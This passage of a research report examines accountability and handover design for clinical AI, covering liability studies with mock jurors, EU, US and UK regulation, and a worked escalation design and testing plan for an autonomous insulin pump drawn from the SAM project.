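People who work on hospital AI have similar doubts. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, one legal and policy expert compared reliance on the clinician to a football team with "everybody off the field except the goalie". Another interviewee said it was hard to keep the engineers who maintained the systems. When engineers leave, they take their knowledge with them, perhaps including which meters feed which software. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) concludes that a clinician's review often becomes a quick approval and works more as symbolic reassurance than as protection.

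### The case for a named clinician

A patient who is getting worse needs somebody whose job is to act immediately, before anyone knows who was at fault. If the company, the hospital, the doctor and the nurse share responsibility, each may leave the next step to another. This may have happened with the Veterans Affairs imaging alerts that went to more than one clinician.

A clinician who is responsible for the outcome also has a reason, and some standing, to refuse what the software recommends. If hospitals treated the software as responsible for treatment decisions, a nurse like Adam Hart, who refused to follow a sepsis protocol in Nevada, would find it harder to object. Despite their doubts, Habli and colleagues accept that personal accountability guards against complacency and supports patients' trust.

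Another argument for keeping clinicians liable is that it can help injured patients get compensation. A patient who can sue a doctor's employer does not have to prove a defect in software that its own makers may not fully understand. Removing the clinician's liability without making software companies easier to sue would leave some injured patients without compensation.

Patients and clinicians mostly want a person to remain in charge. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients thought an endoscopist needed to oversee the AI. *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* reports on British interviews in which most participants thought clinicians should ultimately be responsible for patients' outcomes. Participants disagreed about how much responsibility developers and hospitals should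 share. One doctor, who signs the treatment orders, asked "how much of that blame falls on the developers?"

The German physicians and nurses interviewed by Mache and colleagues had conditions for remaining responsible. A nurse wanted to know why the system was acting and "what I can do if I disagree". A physician asked for clear boundaries around what must always stay human. Some interviewees feared gradually losing control over their work, while others saw supervision as a new professional role. One nurse said supervision has no natural end because the system keeps running after the shift, which makes it difficult to switch off from work.

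The case for a human check also assumes that the check improves decisions. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI systems alone can outperform people using the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. In the AMIE study, physicians' edits made the AI's diagnoses worse more often than better. But those tasks give the AI all the information in writing. Unlike the software, the night doctor could have gone to look at Mrs Cole, but did not.

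The arguments for naming a clinician best support giving that person the duty to act and the power to refuse, and are much weaker grounds for holding them responsible for a design fault. A hospital can name the night doctor as the person who must respond and still accept responsibility, with the company, for the meters and the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes a similar division, in which developers document the system's limits and test updates, hospitals handle local testing, training and monitoring, and clinicians interpret the result for their patient. The prescribers surveyed by LaRocco and colleagues also assigned more responsibility to organisations than to individuals.

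Even a fair division fails if the clinician cannot do their part. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four requirements: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. The night doctor had the authority and could have intervened. But before the shift began, the hospital had weakened its own safeguard on the other two points by not passing on the company's warning and by giving one doctor more patients than anyone could examine.

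### How the public and jurors assign blame

Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so researchers have tested how people judge hypothetical ones. Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues ran two experiments on reactions to missed diagnoses, with 299 and 602 participants. According to Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, where some of the researchers work, people were more likely to hold the hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action when a missed diagnosis involved AI than when it involved only a physician.

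Participants blamed the hospital less when the physician had reviewed, interpreted and validated the AI's recommendation. A nominal check did not reduce blame. This suggests that a signature alone will not protect a hospital's reputation. But participants judged the physician's involvement from a description, and a hospital could make involvement look substantial without giving doctors any more time.

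Studies with mock jurors have looked at the individual doctor instead. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 members of the public. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain and the patient sued. The researchers varied what participants learned about the AI:

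| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The night doctor's position is closest to that of the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed. Jurors might therefore treat the doctor no more harshly than if no software had been used, and more leniently if they learned how often the software's low ratings are wrong. This is some evidence against the idea of a liability sink, although half the participants still found against the radiologist. The nurse's warning could also make a real jury less sympathetic.

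The result fits the thyroid example much better. A doctor who overrides a correct AI warning looks worse than one who had no AI. Suppose software flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and the radiologist is right about 99 of them. If the radiologist overrides the software every time, one diagnosis is missed and the radiologist could be sued. If the radiologist orders more tests for everyone, 99 people have tests they don't need, but the radiologist loses nothing. Extra tests may be justified for a possible brain bleed, but they are harder to defend when they involve needles or surgery for a harmless lump.

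Changing the workflow can reduce this penalty. The same team gave 282 people a version in which the AI had correctly flagged the brain scan and the radiologist disagreed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI's warning. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after the warning, close to the figure without AI in the earlier experiment. But the second reading takes time, so the radiologist gets legal protection by giving up some of the time the AI was supposed to save, the same dilemma Habli and colleagues describe in clinical care.

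*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgments of 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. In Germany, court-appointed medical experts have more influence than American-style lay jurors. Everyone read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

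All three groups judged doctors most harshly for rejecting standard advice. American adults gave these doctors an average rating of 4.74, compared with 5.45 for doctors who accepted it. German physicians gave 5.31 and 6.03 respectively. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, doctors who accepted the advice and doctors who rejected it received similar ratings. Legal scholars had worried that doctors would avoid unusual AI advice for fear of being sued, but these results suggest that doctors may have less reason for that fear.

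The differences were under one point, and participants in these studies gave ratings rather than verdicts. They heard no witnesses and, in the cases described here, judged a doctor rather than dividing the damages between a doctor, a hospital and a company. Still, the studies agree that going along with the AI is often the safer choice for the doctor. That gives doctors the wrong incentive in a case like Mrs Cole's, where the doctor should have doubted a reassuring score.

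### What the rules require in December 2026

In the European Union, the AI Act will require companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If applied to Mrs Cole's ward, these duties would give the doctors a strong claim to be told about the four-hour limit.

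The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them. The European Parliament gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those that fall under EU product safety laws. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) places medical devices in the later group. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes critics who expect companies to rush products to market before the deadline. Software that a private hospital installs in 2027 could therefore stay outside these duties for years, although medical device law would still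 cover it.

The EU may also relax the requirements for medical devices. According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amending law allows the EU to limit particular duties where sector rules already give equivalent protection. Even if applied in full, the Act does not specify how quickly a clinician must respond to an escalation, how many patients one overseer can cover, or who is responsible for the patient until somebody accepts the handover.

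Compensation comes under a separate law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software as a product. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume there is one when the claimant shows that it is likely. Lawton and colleagues called for similar changes in the UK, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still applies.

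In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and clinicians must be able to review the basis of each recommendation so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. In guidance from January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions. It also says that it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

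In a handover, the exemption gives companies a reason to show the clinician the facts and reasoning behind a message. It does not require hospitals to give anyone time to read them, or specify who should receive the message. State malpractice law, rather than the FDA, mostly determines whether a doctor who relied on the message was negligent.

Ambient scribes get even less federal scrutiny. Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at the hospital system MedStar Health, told HealthDay (2026) that no federal safeguard exists to vet them. In May 2026 the government was proposing to drop a requirement for "model cards", which let clinicians look up how an AI tool in the health record was built and tested. Officials said few people had used the cards. The American Hospital Association wanted to keep them because hospitals already struggle to find out how some tools work.

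States have added their own rules. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients about its use. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025 (AJMC, 2026), while Utah has allowed pilots of AI prescribing. The studies of AI drafts show that a clinician can review a note, as Texas requires, and still miss what it left out.

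The UK relies mainly on guidance and existing negligence law. Under NHS England's 2022 guidance, as Lawton and colleagues summarise it, a healthcare professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. Medical Protection, which advises and defends clinicians, expects a human to supervise, validate and sign off AI output. Neither rule would have helped Mrs Cole, because a doctor did take the final decision about her, on a computer at the other end of the ward, using an oxygen reading that was six hours old.

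## How can a handover be designed and tested before patients depend on it?

The law leaves response times and interim responsibility open, so the manufacturer and the hospital have to settle them. They can do much of this on paper before the system treats anyone. Researchers have already studied one example in detail, in which an insulin pump in intensive care is losing control of a patient's blood glucose.

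The example comes from the SAM project (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems), a collaboration between a safety consultancy, NHS Digital and clinicians at Royal Derby Hospital. *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020) describes the project's main scenario, in which an imagined insulin pump treats a 68-year-old patient with type 2 diabetes and sepsis from pneumonia. The pump measures glucose continuously through a catheter in a large vein, adjusts the insulin itself within programmed limits, and learns how the patient responds. The researchers graded pumps from level 0 to level 5, like self-driving cars. Today's smart pumps, which can check the drug and the patient's identity, are at level 2, while the imagined pump is at level 5.

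When this pump predicts that it will lose control of the patient's glucose, it sounds an alarm, puts an alert on the electronic record and prompts the nurse to take over. The researchers left several details open, including how early the pump should alert the nurse and whether it should also text a doctor. The design below gives one set of answers. Its numbers are illustrative and are not clinical advice.

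### A worked design

We will call the patient Mr Ellis. His doctor wants his glucose between 6 and 10 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) and wants staff to change his treatment before his glucose reaches 16. The pump may give up to 12 units of insulin an hour.

| Time | Glucose (mmol/L) | Insulin (units an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 01:45 | 11.2 | 5 |
| 02:15 | 12.4 | 7 |
| 02:45 | 13.6 | 9 |

At this rate, his glucose will reach 16 at 03:45. Staff need about 45 minutes to prevent that: five for the nurse to get to the bed, ten to check the line and test a fresh blood sample, 15 for a doctor to come and decide, and 15 for the new treatment to start working. They need another 15 minutes in case nobody answers the first call, so the pump has to call at 02:45, while it can still increase the dose. If it waited until it reached its maximum dose, at about 03:30, staff would have only 15 minutes. Calling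 early means that some calls will be about a rise that would have settled by itself.

Low glucose needs a separate rule because it can quickly cause seizures and brain damage. If Mr Ellis's glucose falls below 5, the pump stops the insulin at once and sounds a more urgent alarm.

The first call goes to the bedside nurse, who, unlike a doctor in another room, can check for a leaking line, an empty syringe or a change in the liquid feed. If the nurse finds no simple fault, they call the doctor, because the nurse can't raise the insulin limit.

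The message appears on the nurse's handset: "Bed 4 insulin pump. Glucose 13.6, likely to reach 16 by 03:45 despite more insulin. Check line and test fresh blood sample. Insulin held at 9 units an hour." The nurse can open a graph of past doses and the forecast. The pump also sounds a tone and flashes a light so the nurse can find it among the six to 12 infusions an intensive care patient may have running at once.

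Some uncertainties don't justify an audible alarm. In another SAM example, the pump calculates a 70% probability that the patient needs a different insulin scale, switches to it, and displays an "uncertainty marker". A nurse might not see the marker for an hour, so using only a marker is acceptable only if an hour on the wrong scale would do little harm. Sujan and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from industrial control rooms, where designers rank alarms to avoid overloading operators.

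The pump holds the insulin at 9 units an hour while it waits for an answer, because the reading could be wrong. If a glucose drip runs through the catheter the sample is drawn from, it can contaminate the sample, and a pump that kept raising the rate would give more and more insulin to a patient who doesn't need it. Holding the rate does Mr Ellis little harm if the reading is right and limits the danger if it is wrong.

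If nobody accepts the call, the pump takes these steps:

| Minutes after the call | Action |
|---|---|
| 3 | Messages the nurse in charge |
| 8 | Phones the intensive care doctor |
| 15 | Lowers the insulin to a fallback rate of 3 units an hour and sounds an alarm across the unit |

The nurse in charge is responsible for the problem from the moment the pump sends an alert until someone accepts it. Accepting silences the tone but starts a ten-minute timer. If the nurse has not entered the result of a fresh blood test before the timer runs out, the pump alerts the next person on the list.

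The fallback rate is 3 units an hour because 9 could seriously harm Mr Ellis before anyone arrives if the high reading is false. If his glucose really is high, it will rise faster at the lower rate, but high glucose usually does its damage more slowly. The doctor sets the fallback rate for each patient, because someone with type 1 diabetes can't safely go without insulin and another patient might need much less than 3 units.

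### What the SAM project learned from staff and patients

*Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 26 people in 2019: four former intensive care patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four regulators. The staff and patients came from one English hospital with a 16-bed intensive care unit. The interviewees considered the same diabetic patient with a manual, an automated and an autonomous insulin pump. With the manual pump, the nurse has to check about 70 pieces of information before starting the insulin.

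People in every group thought AI could reduce mistakes by tired or distracted staff. The researchers cautioned that experience in other industries does not support the idea that automation simply removes human error. One patient said many people would accept a new device because the NHS had approved it. Patients who trust the hospital may not question what the pump is doing, which is a reason to test it thoroughly.

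The project used three methods to look for problems in infusion practice, and each can find different faults in Mr Ellis's pump.

The **Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)** maps how everyday work varies. The analyst lists activities such as prescribing insulin, testing glucose and changing the feed, and records what starts each one, what it produces, what must already be in place, what resources and rules it depends on, and how much time it has. The analyst then asks how each activity differs from one shift to another and how that affects the other activities.

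Intensive care nurses sometimes gave a drug before a doctor had prescribed it and got the prescription afterwards. They considered the drug's risk, the urgency and whether a doctor was free. This broke the protocol but helped the unit run smoothly. A pump that would not start without an electronic prescription would prevent this, so the SAM scenario includes a manual override and reminders to the doctor.

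The same practice could leave Mr Ellis's pump with incomplete information. If nobody records that he has been given a steroid, which raises glucose, the pump can't account for it. An analyst using FRAM might therefore have the pump prompt the nurse to report any new drugs and feeds whenever it calls.

**SHERPA** (Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach) looks for errors step by step. The analyst breaks a job into small tasks and asks whether someone could skip each one, do it too late, do it to the wrong thing or misread the information. Sujan and colleagues worked with a consultant anaesthetist, an intensive care nurse and a pharmacist. An analysis of Mr Ellis's pump might include these entries, which are invented:

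| Task | Possible error | Result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the call | Nurse accepts to silence the tone, then helps another patient | Nobody checks Mr Ellis | Ten-minute timer |
| Test fresh blood | Nurse takes it from the contaminated catheter | Second false reading agrees with the first | Screen asks for blood from another site |
| Check the line | Nurse checks the wrong pump | Leak continues | Flashing light |
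| Enter the result | Nurse types 15.3 instead of 5.3 | Pump treats a false reading as confirmed | Analyser sends the result directly |

**Bow-tie analysis** maps the barriers that prevent a dangerous event or limit its harm. The analyst writes the event in the middle of a diagram, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and marks the barriers on each path. For Mr Ellis, the event is a mismatch between the insulin and his needs. The left side includes a pressure sensor that can detect a blocked line before the mismatch occurs, and the right side includes the automatic stop at a glucose of 5, which limits the harm.

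The diagram is particularly useful for finding barriers that could fail together. Suppose the messages to the two nurses and the call to the doctor each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail once in 1,000 emergencies. But if all three use the hospital's wireless network and it is down 1% of the time, all three will fail at least once in 100 emergencies. The tone at the bedside and the alarm across the unit should therefore work without the network.

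None of the three methods measures how often a problem happens. The results also depend on who takes part, and a pharmacist and an anaesthetist may not know what an agency nurse does on a night shift. The SAM analysts were predicting how staff would use a hypothetical pump, so the hospital has to check those predictions by watching people use the real one.

### Simulation, silent running and supervised use

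The first tests should use a simulated patient. A nurse who is standing by the pump and expecting an alarm will answer almost any design quickly, so the test should be part of a longer simulated shift with other work to do. Some runs should pass without a call, and others should make the handover difficult:

- The bedside nurse is turning another patient and can't let go for six minutes.
- The nurse in charge is on a break and has left the handset on a desk.
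- The network fails just before the pump calls.
- The glucose reading is false.
- The nurse accepts the call, and then the patient in the next bed has a cardiac arrest.

The testers should record both whether the nurse can set the pump by hand and whether the nurse works out what is wrong. Sujan and colleagues describe a 2014 simulator study of 16 Boeing 747 pilots, whose hands-on flying skills were mostly intact despite little practice. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. Similarly, a nurse might remember how to change the insulin rate but take a long time to suspect a problem with the catheter.

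In silent running, the pump then calculates doses and generates alerts for real patients, but it delivers no insulin and nobody sees the alerts. Staff give insulin as usual. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a proposal for testing medical AI in stages, suggests using this phase to measure delays, how often safety rules are triggered, whether the logs are complete and where clinicians disagree with the system.

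Silent running can show that the pump often loses its connection or that the record of a patient's feed is hours out of date. It can't show how well the pump controls glucose. If the nurse gives 6 units and the pump would have given 8, the next reading reflects the nurse's dose. It also can't show how staff would respond to the pump's calls, because they don't receive them during silent running.

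One unit may also see too few failures to measure how often the pump misses a call. Suppose a fifth of the 1,300 patients who pass through the unit in the SAM interviews each year need intravenous insulin, and the pump would lose control in a tenth of those cases, or 26 a year. Even if the pump called correctly in all 26, its true rate of missed calls could still be as high as 11%, so several hospitals would have to pool their results. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026) makes a similar point about AI that guides gallbladder surgery, where serious injuries are too rare for a small study to detect any benefit.

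Accuracy tests can also miss practical problems that appear only in live use. *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a 2021 white paper from the UK's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, describes such problems in Thai clinics that adopted Google's eye-screening software. The software had matched specialists' accuracy on stored images. In the clinics, it rejected many photographs taken in poor light, including some that a person could read. Staff spent time retaking them, patients waited longer, and some got referrals they didn't need. Queues also built up when the internet slowed down.

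Supervised use should begin with a few patients. At first, a nurse confirms every dose change. Later the pump changes doses alone while an extra nurse watches, and finally it runs with normal staffing. The last step is the most realistic test of the handover, because the extra nurse will answer calls much faster than a nurse who is caring for another patient. The hospital should repeat the measurements months later, once staff have come to rely on the pump.

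The hospital also needs to decide beforehand what would stop the trial. It might pause the trial after any glucose reading below 3, or any call that nobody accepts within 15 minutes. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (2026) recommends deciding who may approve, change, pause or withdraw a tool. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) also recommends a rollback plan, which for Mr Ellis's unit means keeping enough ordinary pumps and nurses who can use them.

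### What to measure

| Measure | Definition for the pump |
|---|---|
| Missed escalation | A patient needed a call, but the pump made none or made it too late |
| Unnecessary escalation | Reviewers judge that nobody needed to check the patient or change anything |
| Time to acknowledgement | From the pump's call until a named person accepts it |
| Time to action | From the call until someone corrects the cause or changes the treatment |
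| Omitted facts | Facts from a list agreed in advance that the message left out |
| Justified override | A clinician rejects the pump's dose or request, and reviewers who don't know the outcome agree |

To count missed escalations, reviewers have to examine patients for whom the pump never called, because the pump's list of calls doesn't include them. They also need to review overrides, since a low override rate could mean that the pump works well or that nurses have stopped questioning it.

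The choice of denominator can greatly change the reported result. Suppose 40 patients needed a call. The pump called staff about 36 of them, staff accepted 33 of those calls within five minutes, and 27 patients got the right treatment within half an hour. The hospital could truthfully report that staff promptly accepted 92% of the calls, even though only about two-thirds of the patients who needed help got it in time.

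Averages can hide the worst cases. If staff answer 18 of 20 calls in two minutes and never answer the other two, the median response time is still two minutes. The hospital should report unanswered calls separately and compare nights with days.

A unit has to keep measuring after the trial, because a new feeding protocol or a different glucose analyser can change how well the pump works. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 conversations with an AI coach, warns that occasional checks by clinicians will probably miss important failures, while checking every message is impractical and tires the reviewers. The unit could instead review every serious incident, a random sample of calls, and a random sample of nights without calls. These reviews help only if someone uses them to change the thresholds or the messages.

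A hospital can also decide in advance that bad results will reduce the pump's authority. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for AI that coordinates care, includes such "downgrade triggers". For instance, if the pump missed two calls in a month, a nurse might again have to confirm each dose.

### How far practice falls short

Published research rarely tests handovers this thoroughly. *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence* (Bailo, Carsana and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 sources on chatbots, screening tools and other AI systems for survivors of violence. Many of the sources mentioned escalation to a person, but none made it testable by defining what triggers the handover, how long it may take, what the system does if nobody is available and how staff deal with failures. Sixteen sources went no further than technical development, retrospective testing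 or a plan, and the other 11 mostly assessed usability, collected users' opinions or audited existing tools.

The review did not search hotlines' own reports, so some services may have tested their handovers without publishing the results. Bailo and colleagues propose measures such as the median time until a survivor reaches a person, and count an escalation as failed if it does not finish within the time allowed. They present these as suggestions, not as a validated standard.

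Their suggestions also show that a design suited to one setting can be dangerous in another. An intensive care pump should keep sounding its alarm until somebody comes, but a chatbot that sends repeated notifications to an abuse survivor's phone could alert her abuser. The chatbot's summary for the human responder should spare her from repeating her story, but she should control what it includes.

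Follow-up after a system goes live seems to be just as weak. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system afterwards. The title overstates this finding, because some of the hospitals may have had oversight that the studies did not report. Twelve studies are also too few to represent hospitals in general.

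Hospitals that want to monitor AI have little guidance. The review *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulation studies. The only guideline it found gave limited advice on what to measure. In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that there were no validated methods or agreed measures for monitoring AI systems in use. According to *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026), the report also found relatively little research on monitoring how people and AI interact, which is what a hospital needs to know about a handover.

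Regulators have not made up for the lack of testing. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Lunde could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search may have missed trials in other countries' registers, but even several times as many would cover a small share of the devices. *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (The Medical Republic, 2026) reports that Australia's regulator announced action against the suppliers of some AI scribes after a year-long review found inadequate monitoring and other problems in their products.

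### Guidance and its evidence

Three sets of guidance cover parts of this work. CIEHF sets out eight principles for people who develop, buy, regulate or use medical AI: situation awareness, workload, automation bias, explanation and trust, teamwork between people and AI, training, relationships between staff and patients, and ethics. An AHRQ issue brief on AI in diagnosis gives hospitals more practical tasks. The 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training.

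| Guidance | How it would help with the pump | What the unit would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| CIEHF | Prompts designers to consider the nurse's workload and chances to practise | How to carry out the principles, since the paper is not a how-to guide |
| AHRQ | Has the hospital ask for known failure modes, add AI categories to incident reports and teach staff when to intervene | Who gets the call and how long the pump waits |
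| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Makes monitoring and reporting part of the hospital's management | How to turn general duties into tests of one handover |

Most of this advice rests on expert judgement. AHRQ draws partly on aviation, where researchers and airlines responded to missed warnings and lost skills with better training, clearer accountability and more transparent systems. This experience is useful but doesn't show that the same measures reduce harm in hospitals. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (2026) bases a checklist for NHS organisations on problems that one hospital trust had while introducing AI, mainly a fracture-detection tool. The trust has since used the checklist on other projects, but the checklist's developers rightly don't count this as independent validation.

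Outcome evidence is strongest for two parts of the design. The I-PASS studies of human handovers suggest that structured messages, taught with practice and feedback, probably reduce errors. There is also some support for sending alerts to staff who have time to deal with them, because Kaiser Permanente's programme, which used remote nurses for this, was associated with fewer deaths. Both results come from whole programmes, so they don't isolate the effect of the message format or the choice of recipient. No trial supports a three-minute wait, a particular fallback rate, a bow-tie diagram or an AI committee.

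CIEHF advises that AI applications explain their behaviour, partly to reduce automation bias. This is a popular recommendation, but in a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model. Sujan and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2020 that the evidence for such remedies was far from clear.

A hospital could cheaply test some of the untested advice by running 40 simulated shifts. In half of them, the pump would call only the bedside nurse, and in the other half it would also call the nurse in charge as a backup after three minutes. The simulations would show whether the backup gets the patient treated sooner and how often the extra call takes the nurse in charge away from someone else, but not whether the backup saves lives.
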